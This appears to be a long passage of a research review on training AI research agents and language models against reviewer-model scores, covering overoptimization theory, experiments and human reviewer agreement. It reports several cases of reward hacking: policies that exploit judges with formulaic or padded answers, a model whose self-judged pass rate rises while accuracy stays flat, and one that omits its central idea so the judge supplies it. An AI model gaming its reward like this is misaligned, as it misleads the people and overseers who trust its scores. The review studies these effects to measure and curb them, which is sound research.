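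The errors may also shrink, since a misjudgment of the whole topic cancels within a pair. If the errors shrank more than the differences in quality, r would rise. That seems unlikely for CycleResearcher. None of its training drafts reports an experiment that anyone ran, so their scientific worth can hardly differ much.

Studies also usually report a reviewer model's correlation with human scores, which are an imperfect measure of quality. If the model's scores are related to quality only through the human scores, the two correlations multiply. For example, if the model's scores correlate at 0.6 with human scores, and human scores correlate at 0.5 with quality, the model's scores correlate at 0.3 with quality.

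### Why more reviewers may not help

Averaging several reviewers reduces errors that they make independently. If each of k reviewers has correlation r with quality, and any two of them have correlation c with each other, the average of their scores has this correlation with quality:

r / √(c + (1 − c)/k)

The results for r = 0.4 depend heavily on c:

| Reviewers | c = 0.16 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
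| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

In the column for c = 0.16, reviewers make entirely separate errors and agree only because they all track quality a little. A panel of sixteen such reviewers is excellent. At c = 0.7, most of the agreement comes from shared mistakes, and even adding unlimited reviewers would raise the accuracy of a random pair's label only from 63% to 66%. One model generates all of CycleReviewer's simulated referees in one pass, so the last column is probably closest to their situation.

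Models from different developers can share errors too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small language model on grade-school mathematics problems with repeated rounds of DPO. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and those judgments supplied the preference pairs. The share of answers it passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against an answer key kept out of training stayed near 0.20.

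Judges from two other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. Even when Zhou required judges from all three families to agree, 55% of the wrong answers passed, up from 44% before training. The three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. Training directly against the combined verdict didn't fix the problem. Zhou also proves more generally that if each judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, no voting rule that counts acceptances in an answer's favor can reject wrong answers plausible enough for every judge to accept.

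Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the model could reason in writing, its accuracy was much higher and the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to around 0.1. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate policy has a smaller maximum gap. This offers little reassurance about CycleResearcher, because every experimental result in its training drafts is invented.

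### When quality falls instead of lagging

With independent, normally distributed errors, harder selection never makes the expected quality worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula:

expected quality gain = score gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error has three times the variance of quality, a four-point rise in score still includes one point of real improvement.

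In their experiments it eventually went down. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized against the small ones by best-of-N selection and by reinforcement learning. The true score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted it well:

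- Best-of-N: true score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping and did not improve the true score achieved at a given distance.

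Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to drafts that fall outside the range of the reward model's training data. Their example is length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length, and a policy can keep lengthening its answers well after this stops improving them. The equivalent for papers might be the number of experiments. Among real submissions, a paper with eight experiments is often more thorough than one with three. That pattern no longer holds when a policy lists thirty shallow experiments, and each extra one takes space from something more useful.

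The amount of preference data also limits the possible gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the quality gain is at most:

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, σ is the spread of quality, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimizing beyond K ≈ log(pM) cannot raise this ceiling, and it risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. More data raises the ceiling very slowly, since doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. The formula doesn't apply directly to CycleReviewer, which learned from absolute scores instead of comparisons, but it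 suggests that a somewhat larger archive of reviews would add little room for optimization.

#### Extreme errors and errors that depend on quality

Training can also fail because of occasional, very large errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not especially rare, a policy can behave almost exactly as before but occasionally produce an output with a huge error in its favor. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays near zero and its quality is no better than at the start. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, easing the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit.

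Reviewer scores stop at 10, and a preference pair discards the size of the gap between two scores. Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards prevent the catastrophic version of Goodhart's law, so it should not threaten a SimPO loop. But if a few papers matter enormously and most matter little, a score capped at 10 barely separates a breakthrough from a solid paper.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed, so they suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues saw came from a dependence between error and quality. Their paper illustrates the problem with a simple example. Suppose a reviewer model scores excellent and terrible papers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but on middling papers they can be larger than any real difference in quality. The very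 highest scores therefore go almost entirely to middling papers with lucky errors, and selecting more strictly by score stops helping.

#### DPO and its relatives

SimPO trains on pairs without a separate reward model in the loss, but this may not avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in three such methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. Runs with weak KL constraints often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. A trained model's accuracy at ranking the pairs was only weakly related to the quality of its summaries.

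Rafailov and colleagues trace part of this to the loss, which depends only on the outputs in the pairs. In their smallest example, there are three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one with the first answer preferred to the second and one with the reverse. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two answers minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer, which is in neither comparison.

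Of the losses tested, IPO was the least prone to overoptimization, perhaps because it penalizes the preferred draft's lead over the rejected one when that lead grows beyond a fixed margin. SimPO was not tested. It also has a margin, but its loss keeps falling however large the lead becomes, so in this respect it is more like DPO than IPO. The extra likelihood term in CycleResearcher's loss should help somewhat, since it keeps probability on drafts that the reviewer model has scored.

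### What changes over repeated rounds

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels between rounds reduces overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds should raise the final true score by βd log k, assuming α and β stay constant. Retraining does not remove the loss from ordinary noise.

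The policy's starting point in each round also matters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared several designs over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. The most reliable design pooled the preference data from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original supervised version each round. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights recovered poorly after overoptimizing, partly because their outputs had become less varied.

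CycleResearcher also continues from the previous round's policy, and its reviewer model never changes. But each round in that experiment took 6,000 training steps, while one of CycleResearcher's probably took fewer than a hundred, so its policy may never have changed enough to need correcting.

Retraining the reward model can also make its errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyze a loop in which the policy's own outputs become the reward model's next training data. Standard methods treat the reward model as fixed during each policy update and ignore how those outputs will change it. The policy then concentrates on outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining on them can reinforce the mistake. Gauthier and colleagues propose a penalty that accounts for the policy's influence on the reward model.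 It prevented alignment collapse in small simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter language model.

In their small neural-network tests, collapse was especially likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality. The other simulations may have been more encouraging because their reward models could estimate true quality more accurately with each round of labels. A reviewer model that reads only the manuscript has a similar limit, however large it is, because it has no access to the experiments.

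A judge's agreement on a fixed test set is a weak guide to how it will behave as a reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small judges to imitate a much larger one. Some gave a score directly and others reasoned first. After fine-tuning, the two kinds agreed with the large judge to a fairly similar degree. But policies trained against the direct scorers showed the familiar pattern of rising rewards and falling scores from the large judge. Policies trained against the reasoning judges scored very well with both those judges and the large one.

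The high scores came from formulaic answers that misled the judges instead of doing what users had asked. The same trick worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which picked an 8-billion-parameter policy over Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A held-out reviewer could therefore miss the problem completely if it is also a language model. However, this was a single reinforcement learning run of up to 1,200 steps, which is much heavier optimization than a few rounds of SimPO.

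*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) ran iterative DPO against one reward model and found no consistent sign of reward hacking. It based this finding on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness, where scores stayed about the same. Those tests would reveal a broad loss of ability, but not whether the policy had learned to exploit the reward model while keeping its other abilities.

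### How well the assumptions fit paper writing

CycleResearcher keeps its reward model fixed, as the theory assumes, and probably optimizes against it only modestly. Choosing the best of three drafts corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.4, compared with 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10 for the best of 60,000, the most extreme case that Gao and colleagues tested. SimPO can move the policy further than one such choice, and the shift accumulates over rounds. Even so, the first few rounds seem most likely to fall on the early part of the curve, where the score and the panel's opinion rise together.

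Normal distributions are a reasonable approximation in the middle of the range but fit badly at the top, where average scores approach the maximum of 10 and where best-of-N selection picks its samples.

The least plausible assumption is that the reviewer's errors are independent of the paper's quality. When a policy invents its results, inventing stronger ones raises the score and makes the paper less truthful.

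In most of these experiments, the gold-standard judges were also given the same text as the reward models they checked. The experiments therefore measure roughly the gap between a predicted panel score and an actual one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not cover a further gap, between the labels and what people want. For papers, this is the gap between a panel's score and scientific worth. Zhou's answer key is closer to an outside check, and in that experiment accuracy neither rose nor fell while the judge kept rating the outputs as successful.

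### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

The analysis so far has held human reviewers' behavior fixed. In a real field, reviewers react to what authors submit, and authors react to how reviewers judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* as an evolutionary game, in which more successful strategies spread through a population.

Authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, which they design around what reviewers reward, and exploratory work, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on cheap signals of merit. Either side can use AI or not. Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work and y the share of reviews that use proxies. The advantage of each shortcut is then:

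- Acceptance-oriented over exploratory work, for an author: α + βy
- Proxy over careful assessment, for a reviewer: γ + κx

A positive β means that proxy reviewing makes acceptance-oriented work more attractive, and a positive κ means that acceptance-oriented work makes proxy reviewing more attractive by adding to reviewers' workload. The α and β here are unrelated to the constants in the overoptimization curves.

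The game has two stable outcomes if α < 0 < α + β and γ < 0 < γ + κ. The first condition means that exploratory work has a higher payoff than acceptance-oriented work when all reviewing is careful and a lower one when none is. The second means that careful reviewing is worthwhile when all authors explore but not when none do. When both hold, the field settles on either exploration with careful review or acceptance-oriented work with proxy review, depending on where it starts and how quickly each side adapts. If β or κ is zero, the two sides no longer reinforce each other.

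In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author, acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 and exploratory work costs 0.2. The acceptance rates are:

| Type of work | Careful review | Proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 45% | 65% |
| Exploratory | 65% | 45% |

With these numbers, acceptance-oriented work becomes the better strategy for authors once a quarter of reviews use proxies. Reviewers switch to proxies once half the authors do such work. The conference accepts 65% of submissions in both stable outcomes, so its publication statistics look the same. But if an accepted paper has a scientific value of 1 when it is exploratory and 0.6 when it is acceptance-oriented, the value per submission drops from 0.65 to 0.39.

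A training loop with a fixed reviewer model resembles this game with y held at 1. The acceptance-oriented strategy then earns 0.55 per submission and the exploratory one 0.25, and no reviewer can respond by checking more carefully. If acceptance-oriented papers are so easy to produce that their authors submit twice as many as exploratory authors do, their strategy earns more even when every reviewer is careful, and the careful outcome is no longer stable.

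An institution can break the cycle by paying for careful reviews from outside the volunteer pool or by rewarding reviewers who check. In the example, either outside reviews of more than 75% of submissions or a reward above 0.2 per careful review would be enough. A temporary reward can work if it lasts until the new habits sustain themselves.

Liu, Wang and colleagues chose all these inputs for illustration and present the model as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any conference. The ranking of the two outcomes depends on those inputs. If an acceptance-oriented paper had a value of 1.2 instead of 0.6 once accepted, authors and reviewers would behave exactly as before, but the proxy outcome would produce more scientific value than the careful one (0.78 versus 0.65).

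## What happened when models were trained on reviewer scores

If the theory is right, training on a reviewer model's scores should improve papers at first and cause problems later, as optimization gets stronger. Several experiments from 2024 to 2026 test parts of this prediction. Most use research ideas or plans, which are much shorter than papers, and only three include human judges.

### CycleResearcher's scores from its own reviewer

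Weng and colleagues built CycleResearcher on open models from 2024, so its absolute scores are dated. The comparisons between versions are still useful because all versions of the 12-billion-parameter policy start from the same model.

| Papers | Average CycleReviewer score | Simulated acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy after supervised training only | 5.12 | 29.8% |
| Policy after one round of preference training | 5.21 | 32.9% |
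| Policy after the full loop | 5.36 | 35.1% |
| Full loop without the likelihood term | 4.91 | 12.0% |
| Human preprints from September 2024 | 5.24 | 29.6% |
| Human papers that conferences had accepted | 5.69 | (all accepted in reality) |

Before any preference training, the policy already scored close to the human preprints. The full training loop then added 0.24 points, about half the gap between preprints and accepted papers. Without the likelihood term, the policy produced repetitive text that scored lower than the supervised model it started from. This was a failed training run rather than reward hacking, because the reward fell.

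Larger policies did no better. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 5.38 and the 123-billion-parameter version 5.15. Both trained on drafts cut off at 10,000 tokens, so the cutoff alone can't explain why the largest one did worst.

CycleReviewer gave all of these scores, which also served as the training reward. Training therefore raised the score it was optimizing, which is a necessary first step but not evidence of better research. The extra 0.24 points could come from better papers, from papers that fit CycleReviewer's scoring biases, or both. The comparison with human preprints has another weakness, because the policy made up the experimental results in its papers.

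Selection had a much larger effect than training. When Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers with the trained policy and kept the one CycleReviewer scored highest, the average score rose from 5.36 to 7.02, far above the average for accepted human papers. Even the average from the harshest simulated referee rose from 3.52 to 6.01.

The gain of 1.66 points is about seven times what preference training achieved. If scores follow a bell curve, the gain implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.66 points. Keeping the better of two drafts would then add about 0.37 points, more than the whole preference-training loop did. Measured by its own reward, CycleResearcher's training was fairly mild optimization.

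### Three experts read the selected papers

Weng and colleagues also recruited three researchers who had reviewed for leading natural language processing conferences. Each read ten CycleResearcher papers, chosen by best-of-100 selection, and ten from AI Scientist, an earlier system that prompts commercial language models to propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. The experts saw the main text without author information and followed the ICLR 2024 guidelines. They gave CycleResearcher's papers an average score of 4.8 and AI Scientist's 3.6.

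| Papers | CycleReviewer | Human reviewers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted human papers | 5.69 | 6.4 | −0.7 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 | +0.7 |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 | +2.2 |

The two scores in each row don't always cover the same papers. For example, the 5.69 covers accepted papers from several conferences, while the 6.4 covers only ICLR 2024. The differences are therefore approximate, but the one in the last row is too large for this to matter much.

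CycleReviewer scored accepted human papers too low and the selected CycleResearcher papers far too high, so no constant correction can fix both errors. Adding 0.7 points to every score to correct the first error would have left the selected papers overrated by almost three points.

Selection alone can produce this reversal, because the top-scoring paper of a hundred probably benefited from a scoring error. The panel's result could therefore have occurred without reward hacking.

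The AI Scientist papers allow a rough guess at how much of the apparent gain was real. CycleReviewer overrated them by about 0.7 points, even though it hadn't been used to select them. If it overrates unselected CycleResearcher papers by the same amount, human experts would give those papers about 4.65. Choosing the best of 100 would then have raised the human score by only 0.15 points, compared with the 1.66-point rise in CycleReviewer's score. Nobody has tested that assumption, and the samples are tiny.

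#### What the panel leaves open

Weng and colleagues don't say whether all three experts read the same ten papers, or report the spread around the averages. If scores for individual papers vary by about 1.5 points, an average over ten papers has a standard error of about half a point. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 2.2 points, but it might explain much of the gap between 4.8 and 5.5, the average for ICLR 2024 submissions.

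Another problem with that second comparison is that the experts scored no human papers, so the 5.5 comes from different reviewers. Weng and colleagues had told the experts to look critically at the experimental design and report any flaws, which may have made them stricter than the average ICLR reviewer.

The panel's scores also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of selection, because the experts read only selected papers from the policy after preference training. Separating the two would have required four sets of papers, from the policy before and after preference training, each with and without selection. The scores show that CycleReviewer badly overrated the final papers, but not whether preference training made the papers better or worse.

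The comparison with AI Scientist doesn't settle this either. CycleResearcher's papers scored higher than AI Scientist's on soundness (2.6 against 2.2), presentation (2.8 against 2.6) and contribution (2.2 against 1.8), but the two systems differ in almost every respect. CycleResearcher's advantage may come mostly from its supervised training on more than 12,000 accepted papers.

Weng and colleagues list as a limitation that the policy could exploit CycleReviewer by focusing on superficial aspects of writing or repeating patterns that CycleReviewer overrates. The human scores are consistent with such exploitation, but equally consistent with ordinary selection error.

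*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) used DeepReviewer-14B to compare CycleResearcher's public papers with papers from other automated research systems. Its own system's papers scored highest on every criterion. CycleResearcher was not trained on DeepReviewer's scores, though some of the same researchers developed both. The comparison includes no CycleResearcher papers from before preference training, so it can't measure the effect of that training.

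### Better plans that are harder to carry out

The best human evidence comes from research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a research goal and a rubric from each of a set of published papers. The rubric was a checklist of ten things a good plan should include. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Its rubric required the plan to be fully automated and to have a rule for when to stop revising.

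The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, received only the goal and wrote a plan of at most 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the rubric. An item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and using money and effort efficiently. The reward was the share of satisfied items, and GRPO updated the policy. The grader did a job similar to that of a reviewer model, though it was not trained on conference scores. It also had an advantage, because it had access to what the original researchers had found necessary.

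Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from the policy before and after training. Three experts judged each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes allowed per comparison. They preferred the trained policy's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 before training. When all three experts agreed on which plan was better, they chose the trained policy's plan for 31 goals and the earlier policy's plan for two.

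The trained plans did not win on everything:

| Criterion | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off for research ideas. Their 14-billion-parameter policy received a research question from an accepted conference paper and proposed a solution. Three instances of a larger model then judged whether the proposal matched the paper's central idea. Two compared the methods and discussed their assessments, and the third gave a reward of 1 or 0.

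For the human test, doctoral students supplied 30 open questions from their own research, and experts scored anonymized ideas from 1 to 5. On average, the trained policy scored higher than the original model on novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower on feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The paper's abstract nevertheless lists feasibility among the expert-judged gains.

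As with CycleResearcher, the test combined training with selection. The trained policy wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it considered most novel, while the original model wrote one. A separate language-model judge scored the trained policy with and without selection on questions from ICLR papers. Novelty rose from 3.77 for the original model to 4.14 with training alone and 4.28 with both training and selection. If human experts would have agreed with the judge, most of the novelty gain came from training.

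This kind of training can easily make plans less feasible, because a longer list of controls makes a plan look more thorough and the policy never has to carry out the plan. Including feasibility in the grading instructions may not be enough to prevent this. Goel and colleagues included efficient use of money and effort in their guidelines, but the grader was poor at judging it.

### A second grader shows when to stop

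Goel and colleagues tracked this problem during training by having a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, also grade the policy's plans. Both graders' overall scores rose at first. After about step 120, the scores from the policy's own grader kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. Later plans contained superfluous details, which the researchers suspect led the weaker grader to score the plans too highly. They chose the version from step 100 for their main results.

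Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated judges, and here it appears in a task close to paper writing. The training grader also rated the plans as becoming cheaper and easier to carry out, while Claude rated them as becoming less so. The human experts' low feasibility ratings are consistent with Claude's.

A second language model can therefore give useful warning, but it is a noisy substitute for people. Goel and colleagues had three frontier models, including Claude, vote on the same pairs of plans as the experts. Their agreement with the human majority was 0.297 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is too low to trust the models' judgment of a single plan, but their errors may partly cancel when researchers compare averages over hundreds of plans.

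Goel and colleagues' results are also relevant to SimPO, which has no reference model. When they removed the KL penalty in tests with a smaller policy, Claude judged that the plans satisfied 29.7% of rubric items, compared with 23.3% with the penalty. Moving further from the starting model helped, at least over 200 steps. Training without a penalty seems workable if someone monitors a held-out grader's scores and stops in time, but the only measure CycleResearcher reported during training was its own reward.

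Salimi and colleagues saw more blatant reward hacking. They tried over fifty sets of instructions for their judge and read what the policy wrote under them. Some versions of the policy learned to write very long ideas, and others became vague. One left out the central part of its answer. The judge had the original paper's abstract, so it filled in the missing idea itself, matched its version to the abstract, and gave full reward.

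To measure such mistakes, seven experts labeled 177 proposals collected from several training runs. Of the proposals that a single judge rewarded, 85% deserved it, compared with 100% for the final three-part judge. The perfect result is probably optimistic, because Salimi and colleagues used the same 177 proposals to choose among designs.

The final judge accepted only about 30% of the proposals that the experts considered good matches. This strictness may be sensible, since undeserved rewards do more harm than random misses. But the misses may not be random. A proposal that solves the problem well but differently from the original paper gets no reward, so the policy learns to propose what a conference has already accepted.

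### Predicted citations as a reward

Like peer review scores, citations are a public record of what researchers value. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations to train a reward model, Scientific Judge, which then provided the reward for training a policy, Scientific Thinker.

Scientific Judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations. Its training set had 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and about the same time, 83% of them from physics. After training, a 4-billion-parameter version chose correctly on 77.3% of new pairs, up from 58.1%. A 30-billion-parameter version reached 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a model had to choose the more-cited paper both times to be counted correct, so random guessing would score 25%.

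The larger version also chose the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of ICLR pairs, although it had trained only on citations. But these pairs were easy, because Tong and colleagues took papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's scores, and the median difference was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Two drafts by the same policy would differ by far less, so the 88.5% is of little use for predicting how often the model would pick the better draft.

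Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study, also as a title and abstract. It writes eight ideas for each prompt, and the 4-billion-parameter Scientific Judge compares every pair, making 28 comparisons in all. An idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. GRPO then updates the policy.

Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared each trained policy with its original version and chose the winner by majority vote. The trained 30-billion-parameter policy won on 81.5% of 200 test papers, and the trained 4-billion-parameter policy won on 76.5%. On papers published after the training period, the win rates were 83.0% and 76.0%.

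Much of this improvement didn't depend on citation data. Tong and colleagues also tried a reward from an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model that judged what sounded important without being trained on citations. The larger policy still won 73.0% of its comparisons, and 70.5% on the later papers. A 50% win rate would mean no change, so this reward produced well over half of the gain.

The three judges are different models from the reward model, but they were given the same prompt, to pick which of two papers has more citations. Tong and colleagues defend this by showing that the majority vote was right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers. The ideas in those papers had already been tested, and the papers' citation counts differed widely. But an abstract by Scientific Thinker can promise a result that the method would never deliver. Judges from different developers can also make the same errors,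 as Zhou found with mathematics answers.

No human judged the ideas, and nobody carried them out. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' true potential. The win rates are good evidence that the policy learned to write abstracts that language models expect people to cite, which is a narrower skill than scientific taste.

### Checking reviewer scores against working code

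For some problems, a computer can check whether an idea worked. *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combined simulated peer review with such checks in a system that looks for better algorithms. One of its problems is to fit 32 circles inside a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

In AlphaResearch, an existing language model proposes ideas, and a reward model predicts the average score that ICLR reviewers would give each one. AlphaResearch discards ideas with a predicted score of 5.5 or less, typically 30% to 40% of all ideas. The language model writes a program for each remaining idea, and AlphaResearch runs the program and measures the result. The predicted score determines which ideas are tested, but it is not used to train the language model.

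Yu and colleagues trained the reward model on the abstracts and average scores of 24,445 ICLR submissions. On 100 later submissions, it was right 72% of the time when predicting whether the average score was above 5.5. Three human researchers were right 65% of the time, and GPT-5 53%. With 100 papers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the model's lead over the human researchers may be due to chance.

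AlphaResearch beat the best human results on two of eight problems, both in circle packing. For 32 circles, it reached a total radius of 2.939, compared with 2.936 for the human record and 2.937 for AlphaEvolve, an earlier system without simulated peer review. On three of four problems, it also improved faster than ShinkaEvolve, which discards ideas too similar to earlier ones.

These results come from running code, so a persuasive abstract can't inflate them. But it is unclear how much the reviewer scores contributed to them. During 400 rounds of circle packing, the reward model rejected 151 ideas, and 108 of them led to programs that failed to run. Yu and colleagues count this as 71.5% accuracy and treat it as evidence that the filter works.

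Among the circle-packing ideas that AlphaResearch accepted and tried, 28.9% produced a working program and about 71% failed. The rejected ideas failed at almost exactly the same rate, so a filter that discarded ideas at random would have done about as well.

The filter might still help in a way this comparison misses, since a program can run and still be useless, and a rejected idea that runs might have been mediocre. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve may reflect such an effect, but the two systems also differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues caution that review scores don't necessarily reflect whether an idea is feasible or useful.

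#### Using the comments instead of the score

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used the written comments in reviews, which preference pairs discard. Its system revised 30 ICLR submissions, 25 of them rejected and five borderline acceptances, over five rounds without changing any model's parameters. In each round, an AI scientist read the latest review, changed the code, ran new experiments and rewrote the paper. A reviewer model then wrote a fresh review without seeing earlier drafts or scores.

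Scores from this reviewer model rose over the five rounds, and by much more than when the AI scientist followed the same general instructions every time. The reviewer model was scoring work that followed its own advice, so Vats and colleagues also used Stanford Reviewer, a separate system whose comments the AI scientist never saw. Stanford Reviewer's scores rose as well.

This result is more encouraging than CycleResearcher's, possibly because the system runs real experiments. When the reviewer model complains about a missing baseline, the system can run it, which improves the paper even if the reviewer model has other faults. But Stanford Reviewer did not score the papers revised under general instructions, so its scores are evidence that the papers improved, not that the reviews caused the improvement.

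The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in experiments and execution, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying ideas. Part of this difference comes from its instructions, which required the AI scientist to keep each paper's central contribution. If a criticism required changing that contribution, the system recorded the criticism as unresolved. Still, criticisms of the ideas are the ones that better writing and more experiments are least likely to answer.

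### Who judged the outputs

The experiments differ mainly in how far the final judge was from the reward:

| Experiment | Reward or guidance | Judge | Result | Independent of the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, training | CycleReviewer's score | CycleReviewer | 5.12 to 5.36 | No |
| Weng and colleagues, best of 100 | CycleReviewer's score | Three human experts | 4.8, against 7.02 from CycleReviewer | Yes, but no untrained or unselected papers |
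| Goel and colleagues | Rubric score from a frozen copy of the policy | 25 human experts | Preferred 70% of the time | Yes |
| Salimi and colleagues | Match with a published idea | Human experts | Novelty up 0.60, effectiveness up 0.45, feasibility down 0.16 | Yes, but includes best-of-10 selection |
| Tong and colleagues | Predicted citations | Three language models | 81.5% and 76.5% wins over the original policies | Partly: other models, same question |
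| Yu and colleagues | Predicted ICLR score, as a filter | Program execution | New records on two of eight problems | Yes, but the filter's share is unclear |
| Vats and colleagues | Written reviews, without training | Stanford Reviewer | Scores rose over five rounds | Partly: a separate reviewer model |

None of these experiments had people judge outputs from several stages of training. Expert judgments from different stages could show when real improvement stops, but the experts saw only finished systems. Goel and colleagues came closest, tracking Claude's grades through training but asking experts about only one version.

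The main obstacle is expert time. The one comparison took experts 225 hours for plans of at most 750 words. Repeating it at five points in training would take more than 1,100 hours, and full papers would take longer to read. A smaller study could still be valuable if experts scored papers generated before training, after one round and after the last round, without any best-of-N selection.

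## How well reviewer scores agree with human reviewers

Human reviewers often disagree about the same paper, which limits how closely a reviewer model can match them. The best evidence of this disagreement comes from experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, in which the organizers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees.

### How much human reviewers agree

In 2014, 166 papers completed the experiment. Both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43 (26%). Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs that year, concluded in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that a rerun with different reviewers would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

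The 2021 experiment covered 882 papers and had almost the same result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23%), while random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. A paper accepted by one committee had about a 50% chance of rejection by the other, while a rejected paper had only a 15% chance of acceptance.

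The two committees agreed least about the top papers. One recommended 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that area chairs also consider things like broad interest when they choose these papers. Still, the low overlap is discouraging for best-of-N selection, which depends on identifying the top candidate.

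Published correlations between human reviewers range from 0.14 to 0.59, mainly because the studies correlate different things. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of individual reviewers. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) did the same for 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles reviewing for the main natural language processing conferences. The NeurIPS experiments compared one committee's average score with the other's. Averaging cancels some of each reviewer's noise, so average scores correlate more strongly than individual scores.

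The Spearman–Brown formula converts between the two. If single reviewers correlate at r, the averages of two panels of k reviewers correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used it to work backward from the 2021 result, and the same calculation works for 2014:

| Papers | Scores compared | Reported correlation | Implied correlation of single reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
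| 60 from ICLR 2026 | Single reviewers | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All of ICLR 2026 | Single reviewers | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ARR, 2024 and 2025 | Single reviewers | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| NeurIPS 2014 experiment | Committee averages | 0.55 | 0.29 with three reviewers |
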